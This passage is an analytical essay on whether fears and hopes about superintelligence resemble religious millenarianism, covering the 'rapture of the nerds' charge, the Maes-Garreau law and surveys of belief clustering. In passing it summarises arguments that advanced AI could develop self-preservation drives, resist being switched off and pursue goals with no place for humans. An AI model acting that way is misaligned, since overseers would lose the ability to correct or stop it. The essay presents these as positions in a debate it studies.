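Singler explains fear of AI more generally as the unease people feel when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. She calls this "mind out of place", adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of dirt as "matter out of place". Her explanation fits the people on Twitter who watched a video of a leaping humanoid robot in 2018 and joked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. It does less to explain Good or Vinge, who worried about what a machine could do rather than how eerie it would seem.

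### AI as a millenarian project

Five years later, Singler and Watts (2024) applied the comparison to AI research as a whole in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. They observe that groups predicting Christ's return, or some other salvation, have flourished in times of social stress because such groups promise a solution from outside. They believe that people now project both hopes and fears onto AI, and that it will probably neither save nor destroy humanity.

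A goal that stays in the future is a loose test of millenarianism, because secular projects such as fusion power and a cure for cancer have also had one for decades. AI researchers can also measure their progress, which people awaiting the Second Coming cannot do. The idea of help from outside fits better for people who expect a superintelligence to solve problems that politicians have failed to solve. It doesn't fit people who fear AI, because they see the machine as the problem and want other people to solve it by not building the machine.

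In *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*, Isbrücker (2024) makes a different criticism, that utopian and dystopian talk both treat the outcome as determined and attribute agency to what is still just a tool, whose use depends on its designers and users. The charge of determinism fits Kurzweil and anyone who says that doom is now certain, but not people who campaign for a ban, since campaigning would be pointless if designers and users had no choice. Isbrücker and those who fear AI mainly disagree about whether it will remain just a tool, and the history of apocalyptic writing cannot settle that question.

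### Yudkowsky and Soares against Cohn's list

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good test case because it states the fear in its strongest form. It claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods at all like today's, everyone on earth will die. Most people who worry about AI are less sure. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten.

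Cohn's five features describe a salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict a salvation, so on a strict reading their forecast meets none of these criteria. A critic might apply the five terms to the catastrophe instead, since it would be earthly and total, it would happen to everyone, and it might come soon. But a large enough asteroid impact would also fit that description, and Cohn meant his list to identify a kind of hope.

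The prediction does not meet the "collective" criterion even on the looser reading, because no group of the faithful is saved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect to die with everyone else, and agreeing with their book gives a reader no protection. Their prediction has no counterpart to Lindsey's believers or to Moravec's people who leave the earth in time. Readers may feel that they belong to a small group who understand what is coming, as members of many religious movements have, but those movements usually promise salvation to the people who understand.

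Whether the prediction is "miraculous" is more debatable. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot calls the superintelligence that "AI doomers" fear a "quasi-magical entity". It would do things that people could not foresee or explain, but Yudkowsky and Soares attribute its power to faster and better thinking and its motives to the way engineers train it. Even if they overestimate what thinking can achieve, the cause they describe is natural.

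This prediction of AI catastrophe doesn't include a date, because its proponents consider the outcome easier to predict than the timing. A doctor can likewise know that untreated rabies will kill a patient without knowing the day. But the lack of a date does little to distinguish the prediction from religious ones. Jesus says in the Gospel of Matthew that nobody knows the day or the hour, and many Christians who expect him to return soon refuse to guess.

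In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligent AI, but they think governments can prevent it from being built. They promise only that if everyone stops, people will not die in this way. This makes the forecast an example of avertive apocalypticism, in which people can prevent the predicted catastrophe. In the Bible, Jonah similarly announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the inhabitants repent, and God spares them. But Nineveh escapes because its people become better, whereas on Yudkowsky and Soares's account humanity would survive just as well if wicked governments stopped the research for selfish reasons. The avertive category also covers the chemists who warned in the 1970s that spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, so belonging to it is weak evidence that a forecast is religious.

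### Moynihan on extinction and apocalypse

The historian Thomas Moynihan thinks scholars confuse two opposite ideas when they treat forecasts of extinction as a kind of apocalypse. In *X-Risk* (2020), he traces how people discovered that humanity could die out, and argues that worry about this is a modern idea, not a secular version of religious prophecy.

Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes his summary of how apocalypse differs from extinction: "Where apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense." The word "apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling. In an apocalypse, God ends the world for a reason, the end shows who was right, and some conscious life usually goes on elsewhere. Extinction has no such purpose, reveals nothing and rewards nobody, and the rest of the universe carries on without us.

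Moynihan argues that for most of Western history people could hardly conceive of human extinction, because they assumed that nothing valuable could disappear for good. Aristotle thought that people had probably developed and lost each art and science infinitely many times. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. When the naturalist John Ray found fossils that matched no known animal, he supposed that the species survived in some unexplored region. Scholars gave up such assumptions as geologists uncovered the earth's long history and fossil hunters found species that had plainly died out. Mathematicians also worked out how to reason about the probability of events that have never happened. In Futures Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he says that people began to worry about natural extinction around 1750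 and about causing their own extinction around 1900.

Some of the early speculation was already practical. In a scenario that involved no prayer or repentance, Lord Byron wondered whether people would one day use steam to tear up rocks and hurl them at an approaching comet.

If Moynihan is right, belief in God's plan delayed the idea of extinction, which counts against the view that forecasts of AI catastrophe descend from the Book of Revelation. But a new idea can take an old one's place, as Blumenberg thought the idea of progress had done, and people could use the idea of extinction to answer the old question of how history will end. Moynihan also had a stake in this, since he worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose founding director, Bostrom, did much to establish the study of existential risk.

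An AI catastrophe fits Moynihan's contrast less neatly than an asteroid strike does, because something intelligent would survive. Moravec and Yudkowsky can describe much the same event, in which machines replace people and spread through space. Moravec sees the machines as humanity's children, carrying on its story. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to pursue goals that any human would find pointless. Only Moravec's version offers the consolation that Moynihan finds in apocalypse.

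### The good future after the danger

Critics can reply that the prediction still includes a promised land, which humanity will reach if it survives the danger. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Anyone who uses this definition has some idea of that potential, often a very grand one. Moynihan himself writes that many philosophers now think humanity may be near the beginning of its history. On this view, people now alive face a trial that will decide humanity's whole future, and a long and splendid age will follow if they pass it.

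Scholars of apocalyptic belief have reason to find this familiar. Hughes notes that very few faiths have foretold a bad end with nothing after it. Even in the Norse story of Ragnarok, in which gods and humans are defeated, a new earth rises and the survivors live in peace. Thelot compares the feared arrival of superintelligence with the war of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought comes before the messianic redemption. In *Apocalypse without God*, the political scientist Ben Jones explains that such stories attract secular thinkers because they present crisis as the means of reaching a society that was previously impossible.

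Jones's account also supplies a test, which is whether the crisis brings about the good future or only stands in its way. In Revelation, God has to destroy the old order before the New Jerusalem can come. An AI catastrophe would lead to nothing good, and people would have a future only if it never happened. People who want to avoid a disaster nearly always hope for something afterwards, and that hope alone does not make them millenarian. A man who gives up smoking, for example, hopes to live into his seventies.

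The reply is much stronger against people who want to build superintelligence and expect it to cure ageing and end poverty if its makers get it right. For them, the machine that threatens humanity is also the one that would save it. Yudkowsky held this view in 2000. He has since said that he would still like humanity to build such minds eventually, perhaps after finding a way to make people smarter, so he has postponed the hope without giving it up. His warning doesn't depend on that hope, though. Someone who has never heard of uploading and wants her grandchildren to grow up could accept his argument and expect only ordinary life after the danger has passed.

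## What does the charge "rapture of the nerds" argue, and who makes it?

Many people encounter the comparison between the Singularity and religion through a joke, "the rapture of the nerds". Cole-Turner compared belief in the Singularity with belief in the rapture stage by stage, but people who use the phrase rarely explain it. They may mean that believers want the Singularity to be true, that they expect it just in time to save themselves, that they count themselves among the saved, or that the belief excuses them from dealing with present problems.

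### From a novel to an insult

The phrase began in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character speaks of "the Rapture for nerds," according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Glenn (2020) explains in *Diamond Age 75 (53)* that the novel follows a military force that guards humanity against godlike post-humans and plans to attack them first. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi describes the attackers' own creed as a nihilism in which might makes right. The nerds in the novel do get their rapture, and their minds survive it, so the original joke was about what they wanted rather than a failed forecast.

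The science journalist John Horgan made the charge seriously in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), his contribution to *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report. The editors called their introduction *Waiting for the Rapture*, and said they had mostly invited people who had neither embraced nor rejected "singularity dogma". Horgan admitted that at 54, with a bad knee and a poor memory, he would love to believe in the Singularity. Much of his case against it was scientific. According to IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, he argued that nobody has worked out the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes thought, and that each mind may be too individual to move to another medium. He then concluded that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and quoted MacLeod. His scientific argument doesn't depend on that label, and it bears on uploading much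 more than on Good's intelligence explosion.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, developed the comparison in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), part of which the bookseller Powell's published as *an apocalypse of self-abdication*. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used to describe a version of the intelligence explosion involving robots over dinner in the early 1980s. Lanier allowed that something like it might be true over thousands or millions of years, but he objected to people who expect it soon. He argued that someone who thinks the Rapture is imminent may tolerate war and poverty, and an engineer who thinks the Singularity is imminent may stop designing technology to serve people. His example was Microsoft Word's automatic formatting of text as an indented outline, which he blamed on designers who think computers are coming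 to understand people better than people understand themselves. But the designers may just have misjudged what users wanted.

Lanier added that the Rapture and the Singularity can "never be verified by the living". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later made a similar complaint, that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable. Lanier has a point about uploading, because nobody else could be sure that the copy was conscious. But living people could check whether machines were doing better research than humans.

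In an essay on Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote that he still didn't know whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system, though it had "all the trappings of spirituality". In 2012 he and Charles Stross published the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. According to Pawel Frelik's review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, it is set when only a billion people remain on earth and everyone else has moved into a network of computers in space. The hero, Huw Jones, is a Welsh potter who dislikes technology and whose parents have joined the network. After jury service in Libya and a journey through the Sovereign Christian States of America, he has to testify before a galactic tribunal that may wipe out everyone who still has a body. Frelik found the novel very funny but thought it had little else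 to offer.

Singler's chapter starts from the novel's treatment of religion. She observes that in some stories about the Singularity, humanity purifies itself by shedding its bodies, prejudices and superstitions, and discards religion as useless. Authors may keep religion in the story as parody, to warn readers about dangers they still face. On this reading, Doctorow and Stross were satirising religion as well as nerds, and the novel's Sovereign Christian States support her view. Singler also argues from her fieldwork that the Singularity is itself an object of belief. But uploading works in Doctorow and Stross's novel, as it does in MacLeod's, so neither book much helps a critic argue that the Singularity will never happen.

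### Wishes, salvation and neglected problems

Singularitarians who want the Singularity to be true are easy to find. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the science writer Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), quotes Yudkowsky's hopes for "perfect health, immortality" and a future in which mansions with robot servants for everyone would be a modest goal. In 2011, the writer Singularity Utopia protested that calling such hopes religious is like calling a car a cheetah because both are fast. That is a fair reply to an argument from resemblance, but it doesn't address the believers' motives. Singularity Utopia also called the coming world "heavenly" and wrote for a website that aimed to make the Singularity happen sooner.

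Horgan's essay contains a better reply, probably by accident. He wanted immortality as much as anyone and still didn't believe, so the wish alone can't explain the belief. People can also have a motive for disbelief, since few want to hear that they may die soon. The reviewer in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right and that readers should watch for their own motivated reasoning.

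The charge that believers count themselves among the saved takes two forms. Doctorow's essay makes it about morality, joking that people who are "pure and kosher" and live right will see the day when their flesh falls away. The joke fits Kurzweil, who had co-written a book to help baby boomers live long enough to reach technological immortality. Thelot focuses more on money, expects only people with access to the right tools to join the "Techno-Rapture", and points out that AI already treats people unequally, for example when facial recognition misidentifies Black and brown faces. Kurzweil usually answers that new technologies start out expensive and become cheap, as mobile phones did. He may be too optimistic, but although unequal access to uploading would be a reason to share it more fairly, it wouldn't show that nobody will invent it.

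Horgan also accused believers of neglecting present problems such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation, poverty, famine, climate change and AIDS, which he thought scientists and engineers should be helping to solve. But preparing for the Singularity isn't neglect if it really is close, so he first has to show that it isn't. Otherwise he needs evidence that believers do less about poverty or disease than similar people who have never heard of the Singularity, and neither he nor Lanier provides any. Many effective altruists worry about AI, and their movement has also paid for many mosquito nets to prevent malaria.

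### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers and live for ever. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and compared each person's predicted date with the year they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

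Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium and named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Under Kelly's law, "most favorable predictions about future technology" are set to come true by that date.

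Kelly's law is weaker than what Maes reported, because it covers any predicted date before the predictor's death, whereas she found dates bunched near the end of life. Even so, his own chart gave it little support. The predicted Singularity fell within the predictor's lifetime in only half of the cases, even assuming that everyone lives to 100. Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't require a longing for immortality. He suggested that people find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, so they place whatever they can picture before then.

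Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the stronger version in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's institute, whose researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and using his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years".

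For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, put the arrival of AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. Armstrong's earlier post, *AI timeline predictions*, gave a figure of 6 out of 37, or 16 percent, for a version in which Sotala counted each person only once.

Sotala also checked the weaker claim that most predictions have AI arriving before the predictor's death. Assuming everyone lives to 80, this was true of 31 of the 65 predictions he could use, or just under half.

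Another test is whether the expected wait for AI shrinks with age. If people timed AI for the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and expected wait in an edited version of the same data, which is practically no relationship.

These results rule out a strong tendency but not a slight one. Armstrong and Sotala do not say how many predictions would fall within five years of the predictor's death by chance. The gaps in Sotala's list range from 41 years before death to 184 years after it, so chance alone might produce fewer such predictions than they found. They also had some stake in the answer, since Sotala worked at the kind of place the joke is about, and they titled this part of the paper "Nerds Don't Get Raptured".

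A bigger limitation is that Maes had studied predictions of uploading, while the database covers predictions of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts accepts that the law might still hold for uploading. Kurzweil is the obvious example, and his dates fit the charge well, but he is only one person. He was born in 1948 and expects a computer to pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as convincingly as a person, by 2029, when he will be 81. He would have to live to 97 to see the Singularity, which he predicts for 2045.

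Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival explanation, that predicting AI in twenty years lets researchers claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. This motive is also suspicious, but it has more to do with reputation than with eternal life. A little over a third of the dated predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, later showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column when comparing experts with non-experts, and they agreed. The error does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which did not use that column.

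Who chooses to publish also affects the dates in published forecasts. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects human-level AI in 150 years has little reason to write a book about it. A collection of published forecasts would therefore overrepresent dates within the forecasters' lifetimes, even if none of them feared death.

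### Forecasts of a few years, and forecasts of disaster

The lifetime charge is much less useful against people who expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within a few years. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gives his age as 27, so on his timetable he could die about fifty years earlier than he would otherwise expect. The forecast falls within his lifetime, but also within the lifetimes of nearly everyone else alive, and his age can't explain it.

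Coxon also dreads what he predicts, whereas Kelly's law covers only favourable predictions. A person who feared AI and chose a date out of self-interest would place the feared event after their own death. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, instead put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Critics can answer that predicting disaster has its own rewards. Russell P. Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, makes this case in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He takes the phrase "grim satisfaction" from the philosopher Jerry Walls, who used it to describe Christians whose predictions about the end of the world seem to be coming true. They feel powerful because they are on the side of a God who can destroy the world. AI researchers might similarly enjoy thinking that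 their work is important enough to end history. This is plausible for some who issue warnings and keep building AI, but less so for Coxon, who gave up his job, or for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger.

Johnson finds an "if" clause in both religious and AI prophecies: some people will survive if they are faithful, or if engineers align AI with human values. But the religious condition separates believers from everyone else, whereas successfully aligning a superintelligence would also save people who had laughed at the danger.

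### What critics now want from the comparison

Becker uses the comparison to draw attention to the AI industry. He argued in *The Atlantic* in 2025 that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as people who expect it to solve every problem. The article's title, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", suggests that some of the prophets are sincere. According to Johnson, visions of an AI apocalypse serve those interests because they make the technology look powerful and inevitable, and some people respond by trying to make sure that they are the ones who control it. As an example, he cites a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon advertised Alexa+ by having the actor Chris Hemsworth imagine it killing him in several ways.

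A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Cigarette makers sold many filter tips because doctors warned about lung cancer, and the doctors were right. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to forbid the product that AI companies hope to sell, which would hurt those companies. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker makes a separate argument in his book that Silicon Valley's imagined future of superintelligence and endless growth in space is implausible as well as morally wrong. If he is right that it is implausible, the forecasts are mistaken regardless of whose interests they serve.

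Ball, a science writer, goes further than Becker and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. In his view, technology companies have exploited old tales about intelligent machines and encouraged the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the best reply is to challenge this framing rather than argue about probabilities. But Ball himself points out that Bostrom was warning of extinction in 2014, and Turing and Good had written about machines taking control long before there was an AI industry. Readers who distrust the companies still need to know how large the danger is, which requires arguing about probabilities.

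Thelot wants policymakers to take warnings about AI less seriously. Thelot describes a six-step pattern in millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds the same steps in talk about AI and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of ancient anxieties. This is a dangerous rule, because one of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If fitting the pattern were a reason to discount a warning, governments should also discount astronomers who report a real asteroid. The AI version of the pattern also combines a utopia and a disaster that many people forecast separately.

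In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Liz Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' "eschatology", their beliefs about how history will end, shapes how they develop AI behind closed doors. Her claim could be true whether or not their forecasts are accurate. To establish it, a researcher would need to find decisions that rivalry and profit don't explain, such as founders in the same market choosing to build different things because they expect different futures.

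The historian Nils Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, uses a phrase associated with Voegelin to explain both optimists and pessimists. To "immanentize the eschaton" is to try to bring about the final judgement of history on earth. Gilman thinks that people in Silicon Valley are doing this without knowing it, as a small group of initiates who believe they are overseeing the last judgement, and that chief executives enjoy being cast as prophets. He also reports a simpler explanation from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, that companies keep building something their own staff fear because each expects a less careful competitor to build it first. Countries have built weapons for the same reason without expecting the end of history.

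Kelly, whom Gilman interviewed for the piece, now says that there is "something to" the rapture of the nerds. He finds it silly to think that AI must either make people immortal or kill everyone. When he proposed his law, he had shared the hope of living past the Singularity and then for ever. He now calls himself a "protopian", who expects the world to get slightly better and to produce new problems as it does. He became a Christian after an experience in Jerusalem one Easter morning, so he isn't using religion as an insult. His complaint about extremes applies to people who are sure of either outcome, but not to Hubinger, whose estimate leaves plenty of room for other outcomes.

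Kelly has a more technical argument against anyone who thinks the Singularity is about to happen. An exponential curve grows by the same proportion in every equal period, so every point on it looks like the moment just before take-off. This is a good reason not to read a date off one of Kurzweil's graphs, but it doesn't affect the AI risk argument.

Some of these critics are scholars of religion, but Bucar and Johnson were writing opinion pieces, so an author's profession is a poor guide to whether a text is scholarship or polemic. It is more useful to ask how the author handles the question of whether a belief is true. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, recommend methodological agnosticism, in which scholars set that question aside and study how people hold the belief. When someone at a Christian festival asked Singler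 whether AI would create "fake religions", she asked what the person meant by "fake". Thelot, by contrast, tells policymakers how seriously to take a warning, which requires evidence about AI as well as about religion. A reviewer in Arc strongly rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's transhumanism but thinks it unwise to dismiss their warning, which shows that a single article can judge the two separately.

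Singler and Eiviler depart from their agnosticism when they write that a 2023 "pause letter" embodied "criti-hype", a term for criticism that repeats an industry's exaggerated claims. Calling a claim exaggerated means taking a position on whether it is true. They also confuse two documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The sentence they quote comes from a statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May. Its signatories, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run leading AI companies, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for a pause. Becker's suspicion about interests is more plausible for the May statement, which committed the companies to nothing, than for the March letter, whose signatories wanted them to pause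 training.

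## Do these analyses explain why beliefs about AI come in packages?

People who hold one belief about AI tend to hold a predictable set of others, a pattern called belief clustering. For example, someone who doubts that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI is also likely to think the danger is serious and to want developers to slow down. Critics often take such a package as a sign of a creed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats Gebru and Torres's claim that a bundle of overlapping ideologies underlies the AI safety movement. If the ideologies overlap in that sense, the same people should hold several of them, which a survey could check.

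Scholars of religion have mostly compared texts or traced histories, and neither method explains why a person who holds one belief about AI also holds others. Their ideas can still help explain this if each one predicts who will believe what.

### Explanations from the study of religion

Beliefs about AI may come in packages because they follow an inherited story. If Geraci and Löwith are right, people in historically Christian countries absorb a story in which history has a direction, the present order ends soon and everything changes at once. Someone who retells it with machines in the central role adopts several beliefs together, without looking for separate evidence for each.

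In *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), the sociologist Peter Berger argued that every view of the world needs a social base, or "plausibility structure", made up of the relationships in which people take that view for granted. Ammerman (2018), in *From Canopies to Conversations*, warns that readers often mistake this for a point about logic. Berger meant that ideas seem obvious because the people around us treat them as obvious, and that they become less convincing when conversation with those people falters. On this account, beliefs about AI cluster because one circle of friends and colleagues takes all of them for granted.

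Berger expected contact with rival views to weaken religious belief. Ammerman, who has studied American congregations for decades, found that believers don't need to shut out the world. The people she studied were most likely to see a spiritual side to everyday life if they took part in activities with plenty of informal talk, such as choir practice or committee meetings. A programmer who spends the day among sceptics and the evening on LessWrong could keep the forum's view of AI in much the same way. But Berger thought that the same social processes sustain everything people take to be real. Chemists have a plausibility structure too, so finding one around a belief doesn't make the belief religious.

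The sociologist Colin Campbell wanted to know why unorthodox ideas occur together. In 1972 he coined the term "cultic milieu" for a society's deviant beliefs and the people, groups and publications that spread them. His examples included faith healing, spiritualism, alien intelligences and lost civilisations, which have no logical connection. In *Cult*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Campbell explains that people in this milieu feel a common cause as outsiders, read the same magazines, attend the same lectures and see themselves as seekers who can find some truth in every doctrine. The Extropians of the 1990s fit this description fairly well, since in Hughes's account their online community mixed hopes of indefinite life and uploading with anarcho-capitalism. Someone who joined to discuss ageing would soon have heard about uploading and anarcho-capitalism too.

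Commitment may hold a package of beliefs together after it has formed. A person who has changed careers or given away money because of a belief has more to lose by doubting it. If the same job and friendships depend on several beliefs, doubting any one of those beliefs puts both the job and the friendships at risk.

### Explanations that don't need religion

Beliefs also go together when one is a reason for another, as a diagnosis is a reason for a prognosis. People who have seen the same evidence may reach the same set of conclusions without meeting. And like-minded people may choose the same field, just as the army has few pacifists mainly because pacifists don't enlist.

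These explanations can all be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart even in principle. Ammerman remarks that people of faith seem to have a knack for finding each other, and once they have, they start to talk. Selection has then brought together the members of a plausibility structure, whose conversations may strengthen what they already believed.

### Short timelines and high risk

A good test case is the pairing of short timelines (an early expected date for superintelligence) with a high estimate of the risk. Arithmetic may explain part of this pairing. The chance of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence before 2050 is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in time to cause one, multiplied by the chance that it then does. Suppose two people agree that the second chance is 20 percent. If one of them puts the first chance at 80 percent and the other at 10 percent, their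 estimates of the risk before 2050 are 16 percent and 2 percent. They disagree only about the date, but in a survey about risk before 2050, one would appear alarmed and the other relaxed. Researchers can avoid this by asking how likely a catastrophe is *if* someone builds superintelligence.

After that correction, expecting an early date is still linked to greater worry in another way, because an early date leaves less time to learn how to control the machine. People who think AI will always be a tool have no added reason to worry, and neither do those who think control is impossible however much time there is. The link should be strongest among people who think control is possible but will take a long time to achieve.

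| Explanation | What it predicts about the pairing |
|---|---|
| Inherited story | It is most common among people raised on apocalyptic religion, who also think other disasters are near and severe |
| Community | It grows stronger as people talk more with others who hold both beliefs, and weakens if they drift away |
| Cultic milieu | It comes with unrelated unorthodox beliefs, and separates from them as worry about AI becomes respectable |
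| Commitment | People with jobs or money at stake keep both beliefs after evidence against either |
| Logical support | A change in someone's expected date changes their estimate of the risk, if they think control takes time |
| Shared information | The same news changes both beliefs, even in readers who have never met |
| Selection | People hold both beliefs before they join the field |

### How much does logic explain?

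In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) come closest to measuring logical support. They used three language models to extract arguments about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared and merged their results. Of the conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers then paired optimists' arguments with pessimists' and looked for the specific claims on which each pair conflicted.

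They also asked which disagreements between two speakers would disappear if the speakers resolved a different one. Their example is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks its dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four of their other disagreements depend on that one, so in this case a single belief about pace explains a good part of the package.

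Across all pairs of speakers, Koçak and colleagues counted 19,499 disagreements about existential risk and classed 12,761 of them as independent of the others. The rest, about a third, followed from something else the speakers disagreed about. Logical dependence thus accounts for a large share of the disagreements, but pairs who disagreed still had an average of about 1.7 independent ones. Something other than logic may explain why a speaker who is pessimistic on one independent point is also pessimistic on the next.

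The independent disagreements were mostly about causes (40 percent) and forecasts (26 percent), with only 11 percent about values. These figures don't count against a religious reading, because Hal Lindsey and his critics also disagreed about what was going to happen and why. A more serious limitation is that the method captures only the reasons people give in public. A guest who picked up a conclusion from friends could still give an orderly argument for it on a podcast, and Koçak and colleagues do not claim to know why speakers argue as they do.

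The main survey of clustering among experts raises the same difficulty. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied, about 10 percent, rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

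Most of these statements are close to premises of the AI risk argument or to denials of those premises. If a machine has no goals and an off switch that always works, the risk probably is overstated. Consistent reasoning alone would therefore produce clusters much like these. Koçak and colleagues found the same split on the podcast. Pessimists described a machine pursuing goals that have no place for humans, while some optimists argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it does not evolve.

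The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Because the correlations group statements rather than people, they would look much the same if respondents were spread evenly from relaxed to worried instead of falling into two camps. Many respondents belonged to neither camp. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

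Field's survey provides little evidence on whether people who expect AGI soon also see high risk, although it reports strong links between risk and "timelines". Field asked respondents when people *should* build AGI, not when they will. Respondents who feared disaster preferred to wait, so in these data high risk goes with long "timelines". The item closest to a forecast is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field reports that 42 percent agreed with it and that it correlates highly with other beliefs. But the item combines a forecast with a judgement about worry, so someone who expects AGI in forty years and is already worried would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI next year.

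More than half of the respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, but this belief correlated only minimally with the other eight. A singularitarian who hopes to live as an uploaded mind would presumably accept it along with the rest, so the weak correlation suggests that most of these experts had not adopted a complete set of beliefs about machines. Field adds that support for the statement was similar across professions, but safety researchers scored it a point higher on a five-point scale than academics did (4.29 against 3.29). There were at most about ten safety researchers, so the gap may be due to chance.

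### Do the beliefs travel without the AI community?

If the pairing comes from a story that people absorb from the surrounding culture, something like it should turn up among people who have never read an AI forum, and it does. *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, reports six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a main survey of 1,409 Americans. The main sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, and about a third of it expected the world to end within their lifetime.

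Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. As Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Billet's team measured five dimensions:

- closeness: how soon the end will come;
- human causation: whether people will bring it about;
- divine causation: whether God or another supernatural force will;
- personal control: how much influence the respondent has over it;
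- emotional valence: whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

Each participant then answered questions about one randomly assigned type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Those who felt the end was close judged the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them, such as martial law. The pattern held after the team controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15 percent of the variation in perceived severity.

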